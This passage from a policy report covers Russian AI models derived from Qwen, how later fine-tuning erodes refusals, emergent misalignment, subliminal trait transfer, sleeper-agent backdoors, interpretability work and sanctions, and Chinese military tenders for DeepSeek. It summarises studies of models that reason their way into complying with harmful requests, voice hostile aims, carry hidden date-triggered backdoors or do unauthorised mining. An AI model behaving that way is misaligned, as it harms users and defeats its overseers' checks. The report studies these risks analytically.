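T-Tech's results show why a company would start from Qwen. On T-Math, a set of Russian olympiad problems that T-Tech compiled, T-pro 2.0 scored 54.1%, GigaChat 2 Max 14.2% and YandexGPT 5 Pro 13.0%. But the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 52.9%, so nearly all of T-pro 2.0's advantage came from Alibaba's model. The comparison is also a little unfair to GigaChat and YandexGPT, since T-pro 2.0 and Qwen3 are reasoning models.

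### How far behind they are

The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's flagship in mid-2026, lists an average score of 60.1 over 15 tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. DeepSeek was well behind the leading American models, so Sber is probably more than a year behind them overall.

The gap looks wider for agents. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 42.6% on SWE-Bench Verified and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some months earlier, ROME, Alibaba's small coding agent, had scored 57.4% and 24.7% with about a ninth as many active parameters. Anthropic reported 49% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The setups differed, and Sber tested a version of GigaChat that answers without long reasoning, but GigaChat is probably a year and a half or more behind on this kind of work.

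A derivative model trails the frontier by roughly its base model's lag plus the time the adaptation takes. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Yandex released its version, Alice AI LLM, six months later. If Qwen3 had the average Chinese lag of seven months, Alice AI LLM was about 13 months behind when it appeared, unless Yandex's own training closed some of the gap.

Yandex's later figures are more flattering, but none of the Russian models discussed here is near the frontier. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) reports the company's claim that Alice AI LLM Flash beats GPT-5.4 mini on 56% of business tasks, a narrow win over one of OpenAI's smaller models, mostly at handling documents. The model Yandex trained from scratch scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Verified after some further training, about the same as ROME a year earlier.

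### What the makers report about safety

Stoianov and colleagues evaluated T-pro 2.0 on knowledge, dialogue and reasoning. In their ethics statement, they mention filtering for toxicity and safety during training, but they report no safety test results. Their public demonstration adds no filter beyond what the underlying models have learned. The model card for an earlier version, *T-pro-it-1.0*, describes the last stage of training as making the model "helpful".

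The next version, T-pro 2.1, was better at using tools, which a chatbot must do to act as an agent. It scored 72.3% on an English test of calling software functions, up from 59.7%. In the card for *T-pro-it-2.1*, T-Tech makes users responsible for any further training and oversight needed to meet "acceptable ethical and safety standards". It repeats the warning in the card for *T-Search*. T-Search's standard software gives it only three tools, for searching documents, saving what it finds and submitting a ranked list, so it can't do much damage with that software even if it is misaligned.

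Yandex gave YandexGPT 5 Lite "basic ethical settings" that customers can adapt, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). Sber has published more about GigaChat. Its professional trainers judged the model's training answers for safety as well as accuracy, and it reports scores on a Russian test in which a model picks the better of two answers. On the test's harmlessness questions, GigaChat 2 Max scored 94.8%, the same as the human benchmark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.1% and DeepSeek V3 scored 79.3%. But Sber's open model, GigaChat-A3B-instruct, scored 75.9%.

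There are 58 harmlessness questions, so the difference between GigaChat 2 Max and Claude is a single answer. The test measures whether a model recognises the less harmful answer, but a model that recognises it can still help with a harmful request. None of the 15 tests on the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card is devoted to safety. Sber and T-Tech may test privately, but their cards offer no evidence on deception, resistance to shutdown or unauthorised actions, the behaviours that bear on loss of control.

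### Why refusals weaken

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, from trillions of tokens of text. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, with far fewer examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this late training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal but keeps the knowledge it would have used to answer.

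Suppose *r* measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, and *L* is its error on some new training data. One small training step of size η changes *r* by about

$$\Delta r \approx -\eta\,\nabla r \cdot \nabla L$$

Here ∇*r* and ∇*L* are the directions in which changing the parameters would raise *r* and *L* fastest. Nothing in *L* rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so *r* can rise or fall. It tends to fall, even if no example is harmful, because ordinary training data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, and reducing the error on them makes helpful openings more likely in general.

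Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests before and after training it on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The share of answers rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly, another harmless set, raised it from 0.6% to 18.8%. The model is old and small, and most requests still didn't get the most harmful kind of answer, but neither dataset was designed to weaken its safeguards.

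Newer work finds a related problem in reasoning models. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, trained models on harmless mathematics and code problems. Afterwards, the models sometimes identified a request as harmful in their reasoning but complied after generating a justification, such as the assumption that the user had a good reason. T-Tech and Yandex rely heavily on mathematics and code problems in their training data.

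How much of Alibaba's safety training survives in a Russian derivative probably depends on how much training came after it. T-Tech used 40 billion tokens, far fewer than Qwen3's 36 trillion, but safety training is also a small, late stage, so another small stage can overwrite it. Yandex's several trillion tokens would have left less of it intact. Either company can add its own safety training afterwards, so the final model may refuse more requests than this suggests, but outsiders cannot tell without published tests.

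CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can deliberately get around its refusals, however robust they are.

### When narrow training spreads

A model that stops refusing has not acquired aims of its own, but another experiment produced a model that came closer to having them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

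On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was just bored. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time, which is a better measure of how widespread the behaviour was.

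They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The figures are approximate.

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | under 1% |
| Trained on flawed code | 20% | 4% |
| Trained to comply | under 1% | 65% |

The second model had bad intentions, or talked as if it did, but still refused nearly every harmful request. The third showed no hostility of its own but would help almost anybody. The second model would therefore pass a refusal test that the third would fail.

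When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, a model trained on the same code behaved normally, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The usual explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would secretly sabotage a user's program, then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found support for this. Training on bad answers strengthened an internal pattern associated with villainous characters, and training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behavior.

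Later replications matter more for Russia, because many used Qwen. Flawed code had only a weak effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases while remaining coherent. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was affected, so a developer doesn't need to be near the frontier to cause this kind of misalignment. The Shanghai laboratory's experiment, in which 1% bad data made Qwen3 measurably less honest, supports the same conclusion.

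No Russian developer is known to have trained on data like this, and honest mistakes in training data are probably less harmful than advice that looks malicious. Yandex generated large amounts of synthetic legal text, then checked the citations and removed incorrect references and laws no longer in force. These checks were meant to improve accuracy, but they would also catch some of the material that could teach a model to mislead people.

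These experiments also have limits. The models gave alarming answers to questions, but they did not pursue a hidden goal over weeks of work, and their bad behaviour was erratic and easy to notice. A weak derivative model that praises tyranny one time in five would mainly embarrass its maker.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Reading the training data would not always help a developer prevent all this, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

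The method also transmitted misalignment. The researchers used a teacher model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

The reason is mathematical. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters θ<sub>0</sub>, and suppose the teacher has since moved a small distance in the direction Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs *x*, which can be about anything. If *J*(*x*) describes how the outputs change as the parameters change, the student's first step under squared error is proportional to

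$$\Delta_S \propto \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \propto \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves somewhat towards it, even in ways unrelated to the inputs. The argument applies only if both models start from the same parameters. Otherwise, the direction in which the teacher's parameters changed has no meaning for the student's, and in the experiments the transfer generally failed between models with different bases.

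This makes subliminal learning a smaller concern for Russian models than it first appears. T-Tech's main teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which belongs to the same family as its 32-billion-parameter student but has different weights. Yandex's new model shares no weights with any Chinese model, so training on numbers or code from GLM-5.2 shouldn't give it hidden traits in this way. However, both companies also train on output from their own earlier checkpoints, which share a starting point with the models being trained. A fault that arises partway through training could therefore pass to later checkpoints even after thorough data cleaning.

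A derivative can inherit its base model's faults more directly, because it is built from the model's weights. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Nobody has shown that Qwen contains a backdoor like this, but T-Tech could not easily rule it out, because it doesn't have Alibaba's training data or records. The ROME team relied on those records to trace its agent's mining.

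### What a student gains from distillation

T-Tech made T-pro 2.0 by distilling two larger models. The company reduced about 14 million public instructions to 468,000, generated eight answers to each with Qwen3-235B-A22B or DeepSeek-V3, and used another model to select among the answers.

The gains from distillation can be large. In a final stage before follow-up training, Yandex trained its new model on worked solutions and agent records, many of them generated by other models. After identical follow-up training, the version with this stage solved 54.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 31.0% for the version without it. Some of the material came from public collections and Yandex's own training runs, so distillation can't account for the whole difference.

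A student model learns its teacher's safeguards only if the developer collects examples of them. The teacher's answers to mathematics and coding questions contain few refusals, and they don't include the filters that run outside a commercial model. A developer could also ask the teacher harmful questions and train the student on the refusals, but that costs money and doesn't improve benchmark scores. There is also no particular reason to expect that copying solutions would make the student turn against its users.

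In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said they targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning. It warned that models made this way would lack safeguards.

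For one stage of training one mid-sized model, T-Tech generated eight answers to each of 468,000 instructions. That is about 3.7 million answers, slightly more than Moonshot's alleged total. Moonshot's exchanges could therefore have contributed substantially to a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 look small, although a few long agent records may be as useful for training as many short answers. T-Tech needed no false accounts because its teacher models were open-weight.

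The three companies did not immediately answer journalists' requests for comment. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek had denied deliberately training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained answers those models had written. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own logs, which outsiders can't examine.

In a July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead of it. If he is right, distillation shortens the lag in capability, while the safety of the distilled model still depends on whoever trains it.

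### What survives further training

Derivatives can inherit good behaviour as well. On the harmlessness questions in Sber's comparison, T-lite-it-1.0, a small T-Tech model derived from Qwen2.5, scored 86.2%, about ten points above the open GigaChat model that Sber trained from scratch. Another Qwen derivative, RuadaptQwen2.5-7B, scored 77.6%. Starting from Chinese weights evidently didn't make these models worse at recognising harm than a comparable Russian model trained from scratch. T-Tech also reports no noticeable difference between T-Search and its Qwen base on general tests, though such tests wouldn't reveal a change in refusals.

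Developers can repair the damage cheaply. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that including a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the training examples, greatly reduced harmful answers. Too many demonstrations made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Yong and Bach likewise found that a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data prevented most of the problem they had identified. Lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for skipping this step and leaving it to users.

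Safeguards are much harder to protect against someone who wants to remove them. Several groups have trained models in ways meant to make dangerous abilities hard to restore through later training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two of these methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test, in some cases just a different random seed, could defeat defences that had looked strong.

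Leaving the dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Amodei also mentions "modular training strategies", which would keep some abilities in separable parts of a model, and calls the research promising.

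Filtering training data is much better suited to threats that depend on specialised knowledge than to loss of control, which depends on general skills such as programming and planning that no developer wants to remove. Filtering also has to happen in pre-training. Yandex could have done it for its new model, but T-Tech builds on Alibaba's weights and has to accept Alibaba's choices about what to filter.

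Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. Testing Qwen before release would cover only the weights Alibaba published. T-Tech's version might refuse less and could in principle have new faults, so the rule would have to cover capable derivatives separately. Russian derivatives would probably be exempt at present.

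## Alignment and interpretability research in Russia, Iran and North Korea

T-Tech doesn't have Alibaba's training records, but it has the weights of the Qwen models it builds on, so it can examine their internals for signs of misalignment. Russia has several research groups with the skills for this work, and Iran has academics working on related problems. No safety research from North Korea is publicly known.

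### Safety papers by country

Only China's output is well documented, because Concordia AI counts it. Concordia's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode based on a visit in July 2026, reports that the monthly count in Concordia's database rose from a couple of papers in 2023 to 50–60 by mid-2026. The host roughly estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

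No similar count is known for Russia, Iran or North Korea. A count would also be weak evidence of whether anyone applies the research. In May 2026, after Chinese output had grown more than tenfold, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter said that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates".

### Three Russian papers

Much of the recent Russian work uses sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal state into parts that people can understand. As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder approximates that list as

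$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each *d*<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction, called a feature. *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. There are far more features than numbers in *x*, but training allows only a few to be active at once. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and guess what it represents. They can then "steer" the model by adding more of *d*<sub>i</sub> while it runs, and watch what changes.

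Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) used this method in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. Several of them work in Moscow, either at AIRI, an institute with close links to Sber, or at Skoltech, a technical university. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and looked for features that respond selectively to words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "maybe". Strengthening some of these features made the model reason for longer and do better on mathematics and science tests.

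Other researchers have since questioned what such features represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), which cites the Russian paper, reports that inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated most of the supposed reasoning features. None of the features examined passed the full test. A feature that responds to the word "wait" may be useful for steering a model, but it would be a poor guide to what the model is planning.

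T-Tech's researchers worked on a different problem in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025). An autoencoder usually covers one layer, so it can't show where a feature came from or what later layers do with it. They matched each feature *d*<sub>i</sub> with the most similar feature *d*′<sub>j</sub> in a neighbouring layer, using the cosine of the angle between them:

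$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the feature carried over, and a feature with no close match in the previous layer probably first appeared in the current one. The comparison requires only the autoencoders, not any text. The researchers applied it to Gemma 2, a small Google model for which the company had already published autoencoders, and used the resulting map to steer the topic of the model's writing at several layers at once.

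The T-Tech group also made autoencoders cheaper, in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Normally the software computes every feature separately for every token. T-Tech's version computes two short lists and combines them in pairs, so that lists of 4 and 8 numbers give 32 features for the price of 12. A combined feature is active only when both of its parts, *p* and *q*, are positive, and its strength is then

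$$f = \sqrt{pq}$$

To label the features, the group showed Alibaba's Qwen3-14B 16 passages for each one and asked it to describe what they had in common.

The research is competent, and groups elsewhere can build on it. But all three papers study small foreign models, and none tests for deception or hidden aims. T-Tech released T-pro 2.0 without any safety results even though it had people who could examine a model's internals, so skill in interpretability doesn't ensure that a company will publish a safety assessment.

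Yandex has also done some interpretability research. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues, working partly at Yandex, studied a translation model's attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model uses when processing a given word. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the half of the model that reads the source sentence with almost no loss in quality. The most important heads often had a recognisable function, such as tracking grammar. By 2023 Voita was publishing similar work from Meta. Yandex also helped to set up the computer science faculty at HSE University in Moscow, so Russia has a supply of trained people, even if few of them work on safety.

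### Iran

Several researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran helped develop a test for backdoors like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where a date triggered the bad behaviour. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2024) describes the test.

The Iranian method starts with images unlike anything the model was trained to classify and makes small changes to them, chosen to make the model more confident that they belong to one of its familiar classes. Such changes tend to work unusually well in the blind spots of backdoored models, so a large rise in confidence is a warning sign. The method doesn't require knowledge of the trigger and can work without the original training data. T-Tech has neither for Qwen, but the method applies to image classifiers. A language model has no short list of classes to check, and a backdoor could affect a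 long series of actions.

A second Iranian project, *ELAB* (2025), is a benchmark for Persian language models. Pourbahman, Rajabi and colleagues translated several foreign sets of harmful requests from English, which gave them a basic refusal test with little work, and added new Persian questions about safety, fairness and social norms.

### North Korea

North Korea publishes very little AI research of any kind. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 papers from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. China published about 860,000. The search used some 800 keywords, including general statistical terms, so both totals include papers that have little to do with AI. It also missed North Korea's domestic journals.

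About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, despite a 2016 UN Security Council resolution banning scientific cooperation with North Korea. 38 North describes two papers in detail, one on controlling electric motors and the other on recognising printed Chinese characters. Work on either topic would do little to prepare researchers to examine a language model.

North Korea showed its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says it is unclear whether its makers, Kim Il Sung University and a company that sells smartphones, trained a model or adapted one. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* says they probably started from open weights such as Qwen or Google's Gemma. A classifier sorts incoming questions, and an on-screen warning forbids political or "uncultured"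 ones. These measures protect the government from users and have no obvious bearing on whether the model itself behaves as intended.

The danger is limited because North Korea has no known large data centres and the chatbot probably runs on a closed domestic network, where a misbehaving model could reach few other systems. That isolation does not extend to the country's hackers and fake remote workers, who need internet access and have used foreign AI tools since at least 2025.

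### What crosses borders

Papers, code and open weights reach almost everyone. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works that connect interpretability to safety, and a researcher in Tehran can read it as easily as one in California. American safety discussions also reach China, where, according to The Cognitive Revolution, a large technology company has an AI agent read them every day and write a report on them.

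Researchers elsewhere can also repeat the leading developers' experiments with public tools. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's best-known interpretability results on Meta's open Llama 3.1, using autoencoders published by others. The researchers completed the basic steps of finding features and steering with them, but found the steering fragile because it depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

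Outside researchers can do the same with a frontier developer's closed models only if the developer gives them access. This applies in Britain as well as in Russia, but the British government can at least send AISI to test a model before release. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no such arrangement, and they are not members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which runs joint tests. Even China was outside the network at first, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes its part in joint testing as uncertain. China does have a place on the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while Iran is not listed among the countries that nominated members.

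Researchers who test models together share knowledge that papers often leave out, such as which setups failed and how to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is deliberately underperforming. A group working alone has to learn these things through its own mistakes.

### How sanctions act on researchers

Some American sanctions cover a whole country, and others cover listed people and organisations. *Commerce Prohibition Policy for OFAC Sanctioned Countries* (2026), from the American steel association AIST, identifies Iran and North Korea as under country-wide sanctions, but not Russia as a whole. Sanctions affect Russian institutions mostly through the listing of particular people and organisations.

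The list has become a serious obstacle at conferences. *Institutional Eligibility*, published by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, explains that American law counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, which NeurIPS may not provide to anyone on the list or affiliated with someone on it. In March 2026 the conference's handbook linked to a search tool that covered a much wider set of restrictions. The Transmitter reports that the organisers corrected this, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

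ICLR, another leading conference, withdrew its acceptance of a Russian team's paper over sanctions. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* reports that five reviewers gave the paper high scores, that in January 2026 the conference offered the team a talk, and that in April the organisers noticed the team's institute and rejected the paper. Machine Heart calls the institute "RAIRI", which may be a mistake for AIRI, and says the US listed it in August 2024.

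That paper was about turning images and text into computer-aided designs, but the rule would also apply to a safety paper. The research remained public after the rejection because the authors had already posted it online, and they had received the reviewers' comments. They lost the talk and the contacts that come with it. In a field as young as interpretability, those contacts may matter more than the publication.

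Enforcement has been uneven. ICML, a third major conference, accepted T-Tech's paper on feature flow in 2025, two years after the US sanctioned T-Tech's parent bank. A Russian researcher quoted by Machine Heart says that several Russian teams have had trouble since NeurIPS 2025. Iranian researchers can face fewer publishing restrictions than Russian ones, even though Iran is under heavier sanctions, because American law makes an exception for academic publishing from Iran. Sharif's backdoor paper, for example, appeared at NeurIPS in 2024.

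Restrictions on payments and online services affect researchers' daily work. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, so a Russian student can't use a local card to rent processors from an American cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in any of the three countries. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that OpenAI banned North Korean accounts shortly before a propaganda video showed university staff in Pyongyang learning about ChatGPT. GitHub, where most researchers share code, restricted Iranian users in 2019 and restored full service in 2021 under an American licence. These restrictions delay researchers more than they stop them, because researchers can copy files from elsewhere or ask a friend abroad.

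Emigration may have done Russia more harm. In December 2022 its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, around a tenth of the sector, had left that year, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Nobody has counted the safety researchers among them, who would be a tiny part of the total, but a field with a few dozen experts can lose a whole line of work when three or four leave. Skoltech also lost its founding partner, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ended their collaboration the day after Russia invaded Ukraine.

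North Korea is trying to acquire AI skills from abroad. According to The Moscow Times (2025), Kim Kwang Hyok, who runs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, though sanctions made this difficult.

### Whether isolated states could afford it

If followers can download both the models and the methods, they might copy the leaders' safety work at a small fraction of its cost. The usual reply is that isolated states lack the computing power and skill to apply a method to a new, large model. The computing power required, at least, can be estimated.

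Take Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has 61 layers and an internal state of 7,168 numbers. An autoencoder with *m* features for a state of *d* numbers has about 2*md* parameters, and training it on *T* tokens takes roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times 2md \times T$$

operations. With a million features and a billion tokens, that is about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations for one layer and 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for all 61. Running Kimi K2 over the same text adds only about 1%.

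Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer has 1,592 Nvidia A100 processors, bought before exports to Russia stopped. At 40% of their maximum speed, they could do this in about seven and a half hours. Anthropic's largest published dictionary had around 34 million features and covered only the middle of the model, partly because of the cost. Building a dictionary that size for every layer of Kimi K2 would take Chervonenkis about ten days, or considerably longer if the larger dictionaries needed more text.

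These figures leave out failed attempts, which usually outnumber successful ones. Still, a large Russian company could obtain the hardware, while North Korea and most university groups in Iran probably could not.

Understanding the results would take much longer. The smaller project would produce 61 million features, and a person reading one label a second, without sleeping, would need nearly two years to get through them. Many of the labels would also be wrong. An experienced team knows which features to check and how to test a suspicion, for example by training a model to have a known fault and seeing whether the method finds it. Papers describe such experiments, but researchers learn to judge them mostly through practice.

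The copying argument is therefore strongest for simple measures, such as mixing a few hundred safety demonstrations into the training data, which requires no interpretability and hardly any money. The skills argument carries more weight when a developer has to decide whether an unfamiliar model is hiding something. Neither argument explains why T-Tech, in Russia, said nothing about safety. It had the methods, people and computing power to run at least basic tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, so probably no customer or regulator required it to publish any.

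### The leaders can't verify alignment either

A gap in interpretability research matters only to the extent that interpretability works, and even its supporters don't claim that it can yet show that a model is safe. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

Autoencoders miss much of what happens inside a model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built one with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced part of the model's internal state with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A plan that depended on what the autoencoder missed would not show up among its features.

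Sometimes a much simpler tool does better. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind compared autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A probe is a single direction *w* that gives each internal state *x* a score,

$$s = w \cdot x + c$$

and researchers can fit one from a modest number of labelled examples on an ordinary computer. The probes did better, especially on requests unlike those in the training data, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. This result is encouraging for followers, because the cheap method won. But a probe finds only what somebody has thought to label, and nobody has a collection of real examples in which a highly capable model was secretly planning to escape.

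*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses the underlying difficulty that researchers seldom have a known right answer to check an explanation against. Frontier developers may have made unpublished progress since then. They have also found some practical uses for interpretability, such as Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To repeat that experiment, a developer behind the frontier would first have to find the right signals in its own model.

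For now, a Russian developer's weaker interpretability probably adds little to its *p* in the formula for total risk. Ordinary security work exposed both the Hugging Face break-in and ROME's activity. Sber and Yandex already have security staff who could monitor agents the same way, if their managers are willing to stop work over a strange alert from a training server.

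## DeepSeek models in the Chinese armed forces

An army can raise the risk from a model it did not build, because it decides what the model can access and whether its actions need human approval. The best-documented case among trailing states is China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which hopes AI will narrow its gap with the American armed forces. Much more is publicly known about what the PLA wants to buy than about what it uses.

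### What the army has asked for

Most of the evidence comes from tenders, which are public notices inviting companies to bid for a contract. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over six months in which buyers asked for DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the procurement platform each day.

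*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several of the requests. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Others wanted DeepSeek for propaganda, commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and a cyber range (a practice network for hackers).

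Two committees of the US House of Representatives found newer cases in a joint investigation. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the aim of one project was to build software and AI agents with four Chinese model families, including DeepSeek's, on a military network without internet access. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

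| Use of DeepSeek | Evidence | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design research | In use, according to a senior engineer | Advises | Cheung and Lau |
| Translation and document work | Tender, August 2025 | Advises | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Medical records and clinical decisions | Tender, July 2026 | Advises | IANS |
| Assessing battle scenarios | Researchers' claim, unverified | Plans | Reuters |
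| Command information system | Tender for servers, January 2026 | Unclear | IANS |
| Cyber range | Tender, March 2025 | Attacks practice targets | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Commanding unmanned vehicles | Tender | Directs vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Drone swarms that target other drones | Patent filing, 2025 | Helps choose actions | Reuters |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | Unveiled February 2025 | Drives and supports combat | Reuters |

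Aircraft design is the only military use of DeepSeek that is clearly under way. The engineer, who helped develop two Chinese fighter jets, praised DeepSeek as a source of new research methods. Cheung and Lau add that some military trial projects had begun, but do not name them. Chinese police also use DeepSeek, mostly for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

The state-owned arms maker Norinco has shown the P60 vehicle to the public, but nobody outside China is known to have confirmed that army units have it. It can reportedly carry out combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters describes it as powered by DeepSeek, but that description doesn't specify what the language model does. Steering at that speed normally requires smaller, faster programs, so the model may handle only planning or communication with the crew.

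### How far to trust the procurement records

A tender shows that a unit wanted a system and had permission to ask for it, but not that a contractor delivered the system, that it worked or that soldiers used it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They found no requests for major weapons systems. The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines mostly three to six months, which suggests experiments.

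Public tenders also leave out classified projects, where an army would probably put its most dangerous systems, so the sample may understate how much authority the PLA gives to the systems it keeps. It may also overstate how much the PLA buys, because many experiments fail.

Outsiders can't easily check the tenders. Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually, partly because the originals are no longer online. They used a language model to translate the tenders, then checked the relevant translations against the Chinese text. The published studies also overlap. The House committees describe a July 2026 cyber-range notice using the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which McFaul and Bresnick quote from a March 2025 document. The two sources may describe the same project or different ones.

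Several of these sources come from people who want tighter controls on China. McFaul and Bresnick argue for limits on chip exports, and the Republican chairmen of the House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Contractors also have a reason to exaggerate what they can build. But the PLA wrote the tenders for its own suppliers, so it had little reason to invent requests for document software.

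### Advising, planning and acting

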